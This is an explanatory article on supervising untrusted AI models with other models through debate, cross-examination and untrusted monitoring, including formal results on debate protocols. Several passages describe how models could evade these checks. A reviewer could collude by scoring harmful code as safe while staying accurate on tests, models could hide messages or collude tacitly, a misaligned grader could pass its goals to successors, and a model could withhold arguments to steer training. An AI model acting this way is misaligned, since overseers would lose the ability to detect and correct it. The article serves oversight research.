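# Supervising untrusted AI models with other untrusted models: debate, cross-examination and the problem of collusion

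## The problem of checking one untrusted model with another

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge. Some proposals use AI models to supervise other AI models. For example, two models argue before a judge, a questioner interrogates separated copies of one model, or one model reviews another's work. Such schemes would matter most if developers could not vouch for any of their models, including the supervisor.

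A 2026 software project shows why people might use one AI model to check another. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude, a model made by his employer Anthropic, translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and after eleven days the change came to just over a million lines. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take a person about 280 hours.

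Two other copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that had written it, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught real faults, including a block of memory that the program would have released twice, in code that compiled and looked plausible. Sumner also ran a test suite with a million assertions and read much of the code himself. Even so, 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now did not) got into the new version. The team has since fixed them all.

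Nothing in the account suggests that any copy of Claude tried to slip something past its reviewers, but if one had, the only readers fast enough to go through everything it wrote were copies of the same model. Human reviewers are worse at detecting defects in large changes, according to earlier studies that *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) brings together. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that AI authorship also pushes developers towards shallower review.

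### Trusted and untrusted models

A model is untrusted if its developers cannot rule out that it is secretly pursuing goals they do not want, even if nobody has caught it doing anything wrong. A trusted model is one for which they believe they can rule this out.

Models are often trusted because they are weak. A model that is bad at planning and deception is unlikely to keep up a hidden scheme for long. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use a similar argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and theirs includes a model that imitates a human judge. To show that this model will not deliberately misrepresent human judgement, they would test whether it is capable of the necessary deception. They leave open whether the argument would hold for a sufficiently capable judge model.

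A model that is trusted because it is weak may not understand the work it is asked to review. Usually, a trusted reviewer gives each piece of work a suspicion score, and a person audits the pieces with high scores. This fails when the reviewer can't follow the stronger model's reasoning. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes developers then turning to isolated copies of the untrusted model itself. Each new generation of models widens the gap in ability between trusted and untrusted models, unless developers find a way to establish trust in the new models too. Like the weak reviewer, people may be unable to judge either a far more capable system's answer or the justification it gives.

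### The chain of supervision

One response is to build a chain of supervision, in which people supervise a model only slightly beyond their own abilities, that model helps them supervise a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Each model may write some of the training code for the next, grade its outputs to determine which ones training rewards, or review its finished work. The people running the chain have to assume that the first supervisor is reliable, because nothing in the chain establishes it.

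Parts of such a chain already exist. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company examined past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. That result is useful for ordinary mistakes but gives little idea of how the reviewer would fare against a flaw that another Claude had designed to escape it. Claude also grades Claude's work. Anthropic reports that the model succeeds on 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks, and a Claude judge decided which sessions counted as successes. Meanwhile, human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

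Suppose the first model in the chain is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. When it grades its successor's outputs, it can favour those that suit its own goals, and training will reinforce them. It can also report that the successor's code is sound when it is not. The successor then grades and reviews the next model, and by this stage the people in charge learn what is happening largely from reports that these models wrote. Adding more models to the chain does not help, because even if each one faithfully passes on the standards it received, it will also pass on any fault in them. This can happen without intent, since a grader with an unintentional blind spot will train its successor to exploit it. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in present models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood.

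One possible solution is to set untrusted models against one another. If the arrangement made honesty the best strategy for each model, the people running it might not need to know which models were trustworthy.

### Debate, cross-examination and untrusted monitoring

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models to argue against each other before a human judge. They arrived at the idea while trying to understand amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by combining a model's answers to easier ones.

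In a debate, two models see a question and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then a judge, either a person or a model standing in for one, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports, and has to assess only the point at which one side runs out of replies. The models' opposing interests should keep them honest, because a debater that can see a flaw in its opponent's case wins by exposing it. The proposal therefore rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder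 to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a question to test by experiment in each setting.

A game is in equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In an honest equilibrium, both players' strategies are honest. The hope is that training debaters to win will lead them to such an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues warn that it might not, because a model could avoid ever trying certain strong arguments, and training can't reinforce arguments that are never tried. They call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. Theorists have proved that honest play wins under certain idealised assumptions. Real debaters may not meet those assumptions because of obfuscated arguments, which are flawed arguments so large or intricate that neither debater can find the flaw.

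In cross-examination, a questioner puts questions to copies of a model that cannot communicate, much as detectives question two suspects in separate rooms, and treats any contradiction between their answers as evidence that something is wrong. Copies that report what they know will agree without coordinating, but copies that are making something up need a common story that covers even questions they did not foresee. Complexity theorists have studied this idea under the name of multi-prover proofs. Buhl and colleagues also see a use for it in debate, against a debater who defines a term differently in different parts of an argument. One worry is that copies of the same model might independently make up the same story.

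In untrusted monitoring, one untrusted model reviews the work of another, often a copy of itself. The reviewer scores how suspicious the work is, and people examine whatever scores high. The risk of being checked pushes the working model towards honesty, since the reviewer is as capable as it is and supervisors can test the reviewer on work whose flaws they already know. Developers may also withhold details of the problem from the reviewer to make it harder for the two models to cooperate. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* describes this precaution. The Bun rewrite had a similar structure, with reviewers that saw only the change, but its purpose was to find bugs.

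### How a second model can fail as a check

A second model may lack the skill to find a flaw in the first model's work. Weak trusted reviewers have this problem, and so does debate. If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues address this by using the same model for both sides, which makes them evenly matched.

However, using the same model makes another failure more likely. Two models may make the same mistakes without colluding, which is known as correlated error. If two reviewers each miss one flaw in five and their errors are independent, one flaw in twenty-five escapes both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, one in five still gets through and the second review adds nothing. Experiments have found that models share errors to a considerable degree.

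Most of Bun's 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a type of assertion (a check used during development) that Rust leaves out of the version users run. Neither the copy that wrote the line nor the copies that reviewed it caught the mistake. They may not have known enough about Rust, or they may have shared a habit of reading the two languages the same way; the list of regressions doesn't show which.

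The remaining possibility is collusion, in which models cooperate to undermine the checks they were set to perform on each other. A reviewer might recognise a harmful change but still give it a low suspicion score. Two debaters might defend the same falsehood, which is why Irving and colleagues insist on a zero-sum game. They considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but objected that the pair could then settle on false statements that sounded consistent. Some collusion would use messages hidden in the wording of ordinary text. Developers can counter this by paraphrasing a model's text to remove any hidden message while keeping the meaning. Tacit collusion needs no message, because two copies with the same goals could each work out what the other would do and act on that.

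These failures call for different remedies. A more capable reviewer helps with missing skill, and a reviewer from a different developer may help with shared mistakes. Neither reliably prevents collusion, because a colluding reviewer can spot problems and choose not to report them. It could score well on every test and let through only the few changes that mattered, which would barely lower its average accuracy.

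### Completeness and soundness

In the theory of interactive proofs, a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier. A good check has completeness, meaning it accepts a correct claim that is honestly defended, and soundness, meaning it rejects an incorrect claim whatever its defender does. In practice, a check has both properties only up to some probability of error.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, illustrate soundness and completeness with a conference organiser who must decide whether a model's schedule is free of conflicts. The organiser checks some of the schedule's requirements against fixed records. If the organiser picks one of J requirements at random, a faulty schedule fails that check with a probability of at least 1/J, and the model cannot lower that probability by arguing. More checks improve soundness but reduce completeness,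 because each one gives a correct schedule another chance to fail through human error. For example, an organiser with 200 requirements might never miss a real conflict but see an imaginary one in every hundredth check on average. Checking 100 requirements at random would then catch a single conflict half the time and pass a flawless schedule about 37% of the time. Checking all 200 would catch every conflict but pass a flawless schedule only about 13% of the time.

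Soundness must hold whatever the prover does, so a good test score is not enough to establish it. Model judges can agree well with people on average and still favour an answer for its length or its position on the page, and a dishonest prover could exploit such a bias. Zhang and colleagues would therefore accept a model as a checker in their scheme only with a limit on how often it passes a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses.

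### Low and high stakes

How sound a check must be depends on how much damage one error can do. In a low-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do only a little damage, and developers can correct the model with further training before the damage adds up. Buhl and colleagues formally define a setting as low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most damage any single decision can do and k is the delay before retraining. Given a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system, then grows no faster than ρk√T. The bound on the average loss per decision therefore shrinks as decisions accumulate, falling to a tenth when the number of decisions grows a hundredfold.

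Buhl and colleagues give the example of a model that does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. Throughout, the developers use debate on both the model's individual actions and the paper, and they use the results to keep training the model. Because Buhl and colleagues cannot tell which errors are innocent, they assume each one does as much harm as it could, and then argue that the setting tolerates a small rate of such errors. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

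In a high-stakes setting, where even one error is unacceptable, a low average error rate is little reassurance. A model could behave well thousands of times and fail on the one occasion that matters, and retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues say that developers would then need assurance that the model is not merely acting aligned during training, which they expect to be much harder to get. The stakes can be low or high for the same piece of software, depending on the error. Bun's team could repair 19 regressions after they turned up, but a deliberate back door in a program with millions of downloads might cause harm before anyone found it.

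## Proofs about debate: when the honest side can win

Proofs that honest play can win a debate make different assumptions about the debaters and their arguments. Theorists call the debaters Alice and Bob. In most versions, Alice gives an answer and defends it while Bob looks for faults. A protocol, or set of rules for the debate, is complete if an honest Alice can always win with a correct answer, and sound if Bob can defeat any incorrect one.

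### Human judgement as an oracle

A proof needs a mathematical stand-in for the human judge. Theorists usually choose an oracle, a function that takes a short question and returns yes or no. An algorithm can ask the oracle questions but cannot see how it works.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts contracts. It takes human judgement to tell whether a clause means what the client wants, and one misplaced comma can cost millions. An expert could check the whole contract by answering a very large number of small questions, but no developer could pay for that on every draft during training. The aim is therefore to reach the expert's verdict while asking people as few questions as possible.

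In this model the debaters can consult the oracle too. A real person answers the judge's questions, while a debater uses what it learned in training to predict what a person would say. Predictions take little compute, so a debater can make thousands of them for each question that a person answers.

The oracle's answers count as correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for people who answer the same question differently on different days, by treating each answer as an independent random draw. However, a mistake that nearly everyone makes would count as the truth.

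The oracle is also the reason theorists wanted two debaters. Complexity theorists have long known how one powerful prover can convince a weak verifier of facts that are very hard to check, but the methods require an exact description of the computation, such as its code, and nobody has one for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the best-known theorems of this kind are false when the computation includes questions to a black box, and that having two provers compete avoids this problem.

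### Debaters with unlimited computing power

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. On its own, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If one model gives it an answer and evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Each further turn of debate expands the range of questions it can settle.

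If the number of turns can grow polynomially too, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps.

The proof is short because a debate has the same form as a standard description of PSPACE. Alice wins if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another statement such that, whatever Bob replies to that, and so on, the judge H ends up accepting. In symbols, where q is the question and each x is a statement, the condition is

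∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time H that makes this formula true exactly when the answer is yes, so Alice has a winning strategy when the answer is yes and Bob has one when it is no.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left, which takes about n rounds. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

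The judge does not have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits it must inspect. Suppose that a circuit made of simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks that gate's two inputs and its output. Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or 33 for a circuit of a billion gates. The paper calls this "cross-examination", but Bob only points to one faulty step, and nobody questions separated copies of a model.

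By applying the same trick to the judge's calculation, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n for any problem that debate can efficiently decide. They give a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, which is roughly log₂ of a million and the least that any problem depending on its whole input could require. Harder problems may require somewhat more. If the computation has n² gates, the formula gives 43 bits. The judge still reads very little, but the debaters do a great deal of work, since Alice writes out the entire computation and Bob has to find the faulty gate in it.

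### Obfuscated arguments

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which of Alice's two counts is false, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes about 2^(n/2) steps. For primes below 2²⁰⁰, the debate would last only about 200 rounds, but Bob would need about 10³⁰ steps to play it well. A real model could not do that much computation, so even if it were certain that Alice was wrong, it might not be able to tell which half to challenge.

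In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* how a dishonest debater could exploit this, a tactic they had noticed in debates between people. They call the result an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which few of its many steps are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If the judge picks a step to check, it will almost certainly be correct.

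Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has some. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. One of these must be false, but an honest opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range without the opponent learning which part contains a factor.

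Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments that rest on factoring. They worry more about a general recipe, in which the dishonest debater chooses a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process to defend the sub-claim. After many repetitions, it has either arrived at something true or collected a large number of plausible falsehoods to build on.

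The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, because a correct argument may also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then say that it probably contains a mistake somewhere, and the honest debater may be unable to show that the opponent would have found the mistake if it existed. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument, two conflicting estimates of its reliability, and a sample step that turns out to be correct.

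If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the guarantee covers only a class of problems called MA, instead of PSPACE. A correct answer to a problem in MA has a complete written proof that a polynomial-time checker, which may use random choices, can verify. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it would need many flaws to be wrong.

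### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocols work within the limit on computing power and avoid breaking questions down repeatedly. In the basic version, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob goes through the steps, predicting what a person would say about each, and points to one he thinks is wrong. A person then judges that step. Obfuscation does not help Alice, because Bob has enough computing power to look at every step of any argument she could write.

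"Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge do limited work. For a computation that takes T steps and uses S units of memory, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T and the judge's roughly as S log T. The number of human answers stays constant however long the computation is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When human answers are random, it wins only with a probability above one half, so developers would repeat the debate and take the majority result.

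The protocol requires that Alice can write out her argument in full. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining how and why every part works in enough detail to answer any reasonable objection in advance. Many experts reach sound conclusions from experience and could not produce such a document. The original scheme was appealing because debaters could go straight to the disputed point and leave the rest unwritten.

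### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a protocol that again breaks questions down. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who now only has to give reasonable probabilities rather than find the flaw.

Bob begins by estimating the probability that the answer to the original question is yes. Alice divides the question into q sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is. Alice then chooses a sub-claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim for d rounds, until they reach a question that a person can answer directly.

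Alice scores points when Bob's estimate for a claim disagrees with his estimates for its parts, or with the human answer at the end, provided she correctly predicted the direction of his error. The points at stake grow in each round. Bob might keep Alice from scoring early on by lying consistently, but when his estimates clash with the truth, an honest Alice wins back more than she has lost.

Now suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a one-in-ten chance of being false. The sub-claim Alice selects is almost certainly true, so his estimate is off by only a tenth and she gains very little. If she does the same in the next round, his error falls to a hundredth.

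Bob can use the same low estimates against an honest argument. If a correct claim depends on ten sub-claims that must all be true, small doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole, and Alice cannot show that any single estimate is far off. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. When ρ is small, small doubts about the sub-claims create only a small doubt about the conclusion.

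The 2025 version of the main theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* used an incorrect definition of stability. It limited changes in conditional probabilities (the probability of one sub-claim given the answers to others) when it should have limited changes in marginal probabilities (the probability of each sub-claim taken alone). The definitions differ when doubts about the sub-claims are correlated. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the corrected July 2026 paper (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026).

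The corrected theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply to it. Alice moves first. If she can nearly always find a stable argument and answer its sub-claims, with each condition failing on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, then in every such equilibrium she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds, she answers more than 95% correctly, provided that each condition fails on no more than one question in 25,600.

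Soundness does not require stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments she will tend to lose, even when she is right, and developers can see from her low average score that training has not worked. This is a safe way to fail, but the theorem has several other limits:

- It covers average performance, so it allows some wrong answers, which is not good enough in a high-stakes setting.
- The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him requires knowing the true answers. Whether ordinary training would find him is a separate question.
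- The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2^(3q). That is about a billion for ten sub-claims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99, so each step has to divide a claim into only a few parts.

In a comment on the forum announcement, Barnes called the formal work impressive but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that break questions down. She found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the title a little misleading. Irving agreed, and hoped for more debates between people and for sets of questions designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, because he thought most later experiments had been too weak to detect them.

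Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the debate safety case, asked whether the result should count for more, given that obfuscation now threatened only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. A judge can easily get soundness by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to accept the honest arguments that look similar, and she did not think the protocol managed this for the examples in the 2020 post. The theorem supports her, since it does not guarantee a win for an honest debater whose only arguments are unstable. Pfau's point still matters for safety, because rejecting a true claim usually does less harm than accepting a false one.

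### Sampling in proportion to sensitivity

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Before it starts, everyone agrees on a rule for combining the answers to sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit ρ. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, divides it into q sub-claims and says which of them are true. If the agreed rule does not lead from these answers to her original answer, she loses.
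2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The debate moves to that sub-claim, and they repeat the first two steps.
4. After d levels, a person answers the small question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches and loses if it does not.

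The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. Bob then chooses each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

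If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it. Those wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob's random choice selects one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, in which case Alice must defend another false claim at the next level. Over d levels, the probability that she is caught is at least (1/ρ)^d. An honest Alice always wins if she can find arguments that stay within the limit.

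Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that holds if most of the published papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and ignores the rest, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. Checking a random paper from the 66 exposes a lie with a probability of at least 17/66, or about one in four. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about one of them is enough to overturn the majority. The sensitivity is then 50, and Bob may have to check all 50 papers.

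Now suppose that each paper's support is a claim that depends on 99 smaller ones, and each of those depends on 99 more. Checking everything would mean looking at 99³ = 970,299 small questions. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, one run of the debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim. About 293 independent runs raise the chance of catching it at least once to 99%. If the split at every level were as close as 50 out of 99, a single run would be guaranteed only a 1 in 125,000 chance of catching it.

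A cleverer protocol could not do much better. Li and colleagues prove that, when every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that can only query human judgement needs on the order of ρ^d queries. To be right 99% of the time in the example above, it would need at least 63. This holds even if Bob is honest and the checker sees the whole argument. The proof also makes precise what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, that judges can trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires dropping the assumption that human judgement is a black box, but they doubt that anyone could do this by reading the "code" of human judgement.

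The October protocol also has a stronger kind of equilibrium, in which Bob has a dominant strategy, meaning one he can follow without knowing what Alice will do. Under the prover-estimator rules, Bob has a good reply to each dishonest Alice but may need a different one for each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he can keep up with her. In the October protocol, Bob can use the same sampling method against every Alice and on every question, which should make training more stable.

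"Dominant" is slightly too strong for a single run, because if Bob happened to know where the lie was, he would do better by going straight to it. Repeating the debate enough times almost eliminates this advantage.

### Collusion and a program in Bob's place

All these soundness proofs assume that Bob plays to win. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists this as a weakness of debate, along with the assumptions that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. If Bob colludes with Alice in the example of the 66 papers, he can always choose one of the 49 that she described correctly, and the human judge will never see a false claim. In the doubly-efficient protocol, people give no feedback after training ends, and users trust Alice's output as long as Bob does not object, so a colluding Bob would only have to keep quiet. Experiments are needed to find out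 whether real models would play to win.

The October protocol may avoid this problem. Bob's honest strategy is a fixed calculation followed by a random choice, so an ordinary computer program might carry it out. Alice would then have no second model to collude with. Li and colleagues do not propose this, but their proof fits the idea well, because the bound ρ^(−d) holds whatever Alice does, provided that Bob follows the rule. They also note that Bob never has to work out which of Alice's answers are wrong, and their lower bound treats Bob and the judge as a single checker. An estimator in the 2025 protocol would be much harder to replace with a program, because his probabilities must suit the particular Alice he faces.

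Chen and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method. They construct single-prover proofs for robust computations, meaning those whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. The verifier can then spot-check a few answers and ignore the rest. Their method needs a complete description of the computation at the start, while the October protocol lets Alice divide up her claim as she goes. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work for every computation. If the result depends on every human answer, an efficient verifier can't check enough of them.

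So the inference holds within the mathematical model, at least for arguments of low sensitivity. The program would need care, because its calculation could involve as many as 2^q sensitive blocks if the combining rule is unusual. A majority vote has a simple formula. Removing the second model would also leave people relying on several other things.

One is the human answer at the end of each run. In the example, people would answer about 293 questions to check one claim. If they made an independent mistake on one question in a hundred, an honest Alice would get through all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. Developers would have to tolerate a few failures and run the debate many more times to tell honest claims from false ones. If people consistently got certain questions wrong, Alice could rest a false claim on those questions, and repeating the debate would not help. Developers might save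 time by using a model that imitates the human judge, but they would then again have a second model to worry about.

The agreed rule matters just as much. It has to reject any division of a claim that does not support the conclusion, and Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify that the rule does this. That could be difficult in practice. A majority vote among 99 papers is convincing only if they are the right 99, and Alice might leave out papers that disagree with her. A program that samples from her list would not detect the omission, but someone who knew the field might, as might a capable model playing Bob if it were trying to win.

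A capable Bob could also save people a lot of work. He could search the argument by predicting human answers, then bring the judge one faulty step. A program can't make such predictions, so it has to send a question to a person in every run. This is practical when ρ is 4 and the argument is three levels deep. But some arguments, such as long mathematical proofs, fail if any one step is wrong. If each level has 99 steps that must all be correct, the sensitivity ρ is 99, and the program would need about 4.5 million runs to be 99% sure of catching a single error. That is more than it would take to check all 970,299 steps.

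## Proofs about questioning separated copies of a model

The proofs about debate assume that every claim has one fixed meaning. Many claims in ordinary language do not, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates they ran between people at OpenAI, calls this the ambiguity problem.

Their simplest example is about prime numbers. Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports this by saying that three primes lie between 0 and 5, and two lie between 5 and 10. If Bob attacks the first part, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he attacks the second part, she lists 5 and 7. Each part is true under the meaning of "between" she picks for it, but she has counted 5 twice.

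More generally, Alice argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two readings. It is true only on the first and implies Y only on the second. When Bob attacks either claim, she defends it using the reading on which it holds.

Bob could deal with the primes example by asking what "between" means. The physics debates at OpenAI were harder because each argument had to fit into 250 characters. One question concerned an iceberg containing an air bubble, floating in a tub of water. When the air escapes, the displacement of "the iceberg" goes up if the term means only the remaining ice, and stays the same if it means the ice and the air together. Bob could try to explain that Alice had switched between the two meanings, but this used up his space and judges found it hard to follow. Judges could not simply penalise vague claims, because an honest debater also had to leave terms undefined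 to stay within the limit.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

Barnes and colleagues propose cross-examination as the remedy. Bob asks a short question about something Alice wrote earlier, and a copy of Alice, as she was just after writing it, answers. The copy has no access to anything that happened later, so it cannot tailor its answer to the part of the argument Bob has chosen to attack. Bob can put the same question to perhaps ten copies and choose which answer to show the judge, who reads only what the debaters quote.

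This is easy to set up with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that developers can run several copies, or query one model after removing the later messages from the text it sees. People cannot copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues suggested, but had not tested, using teams of two. One partner leaves the room and later answers the question knowing only what had happened up to the disputed claim.

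In the primes example, Bob asks the earlier copies whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If they say no, Alice's second claim is false, because only 7 is left. If they say yes, her two ranges overlap and she cannot add the counts. If the copies disagree, Bob shows the judge both answers. Alice therefore has to either settle the details of her argument at the start, which lets Bob go straight to the flaw, or contradict herself. She could also avoid giving a clear answer, but Bob can quote the evasion if she relies on the claim later. Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

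Bob's freedom to choose among answers also puts honest debaters at risk. If a copy of an honest Alice misreads a question one time in a hundred, Bob has a nearly 10% chance of getting at least one mistaken answer from ten copies. One reader of the writeup raised the related problem that a debater could ask something so obscure that two honest copies would probably answer it differently. The judge needs some understanding of the subject to decide whether a contradiction matters.

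### From PSPACE to NEXP

According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. A yes-or-no problem is in NEXP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time, meaning at most 2^p(n) steps on an input of length n, for some polynomial p. The proof may be exponentially long. One example is deciding whether anything satisfies an exponentially long list of constraints generated by a short program. NEXP contains everything in PSPACE, and theorists believe, but have not proved, that it contains more.

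Barnes and colleagues illustrate the gain with a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps and uses more memory than the judge could read. Alice claims a false result. In an ordinary debate, she would describe the contents of the memory at the halfway point, and she and Bob would keep halving the dispute as in the prime-counting debate. But her description has to be short, so it may fit exponentially many memory states. Some of these follow from the starting point and others lead to her result, but none does both. Whichever half Bob attacks, she can say she meant a state that makes that half correct.

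With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any single bit of the computation's memory at any point in the computation. Suppose her copies give one answer to each question more than half the time. Those answers define a complete history of the computation, although nobody writes it down. Since the history ends in a false result, at least one step must break the rules, and Bob steers the debate to that step. Alice then has to state the few bits involved. If they match the history, the judge can see that the step is wrong. Otherwise, Bob asks several early copies for the same bits and shows the judge the contradiction. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, would take about 100 rounds.

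This works only if Bob can predict how the copies will answer, because he cannot ask about 10³⁰ separate moments. Barnes and colleagues justify the assumption by making both debaters copies of the same model, so that each knows everything the other knows. This is a demanding assumption for real models, because two equally able copies may each spend their effort on their own side and know little about the other's. Developers could reduce this difference in knowledge by using one shared computation to produce both sides' statements, but Bob would still have to find a single bad step in an exponentially long history. Barnes and colleagues soon met this difficulty in their debates, and it led to the later work on obfuscated arguments.

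Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, and worried that this would make training unstable. Alice needs her copies to agree with one another, but she does not want Bob to predict them. As an analogy, they described two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies of the same player, and a team loses if its members make different moves. A team that always plays rock will lose to opponents who think the same way and predict its move. If the members choose at random, they match only one time in three.

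*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares training schemes by the hardest problems that an optimal model would answer correctly under each, and places debate with cross-examination above ordinary debate. A commenter objected that nobody can build a machine that solves such problems, so a safety argument about optimal play does not apply to real machines. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably works with unlimited data. Both points seem right. The NEXP result is a reason to try cross-examination, but it gives no assurance about any particular model trained that way.

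### Provers that share a goal

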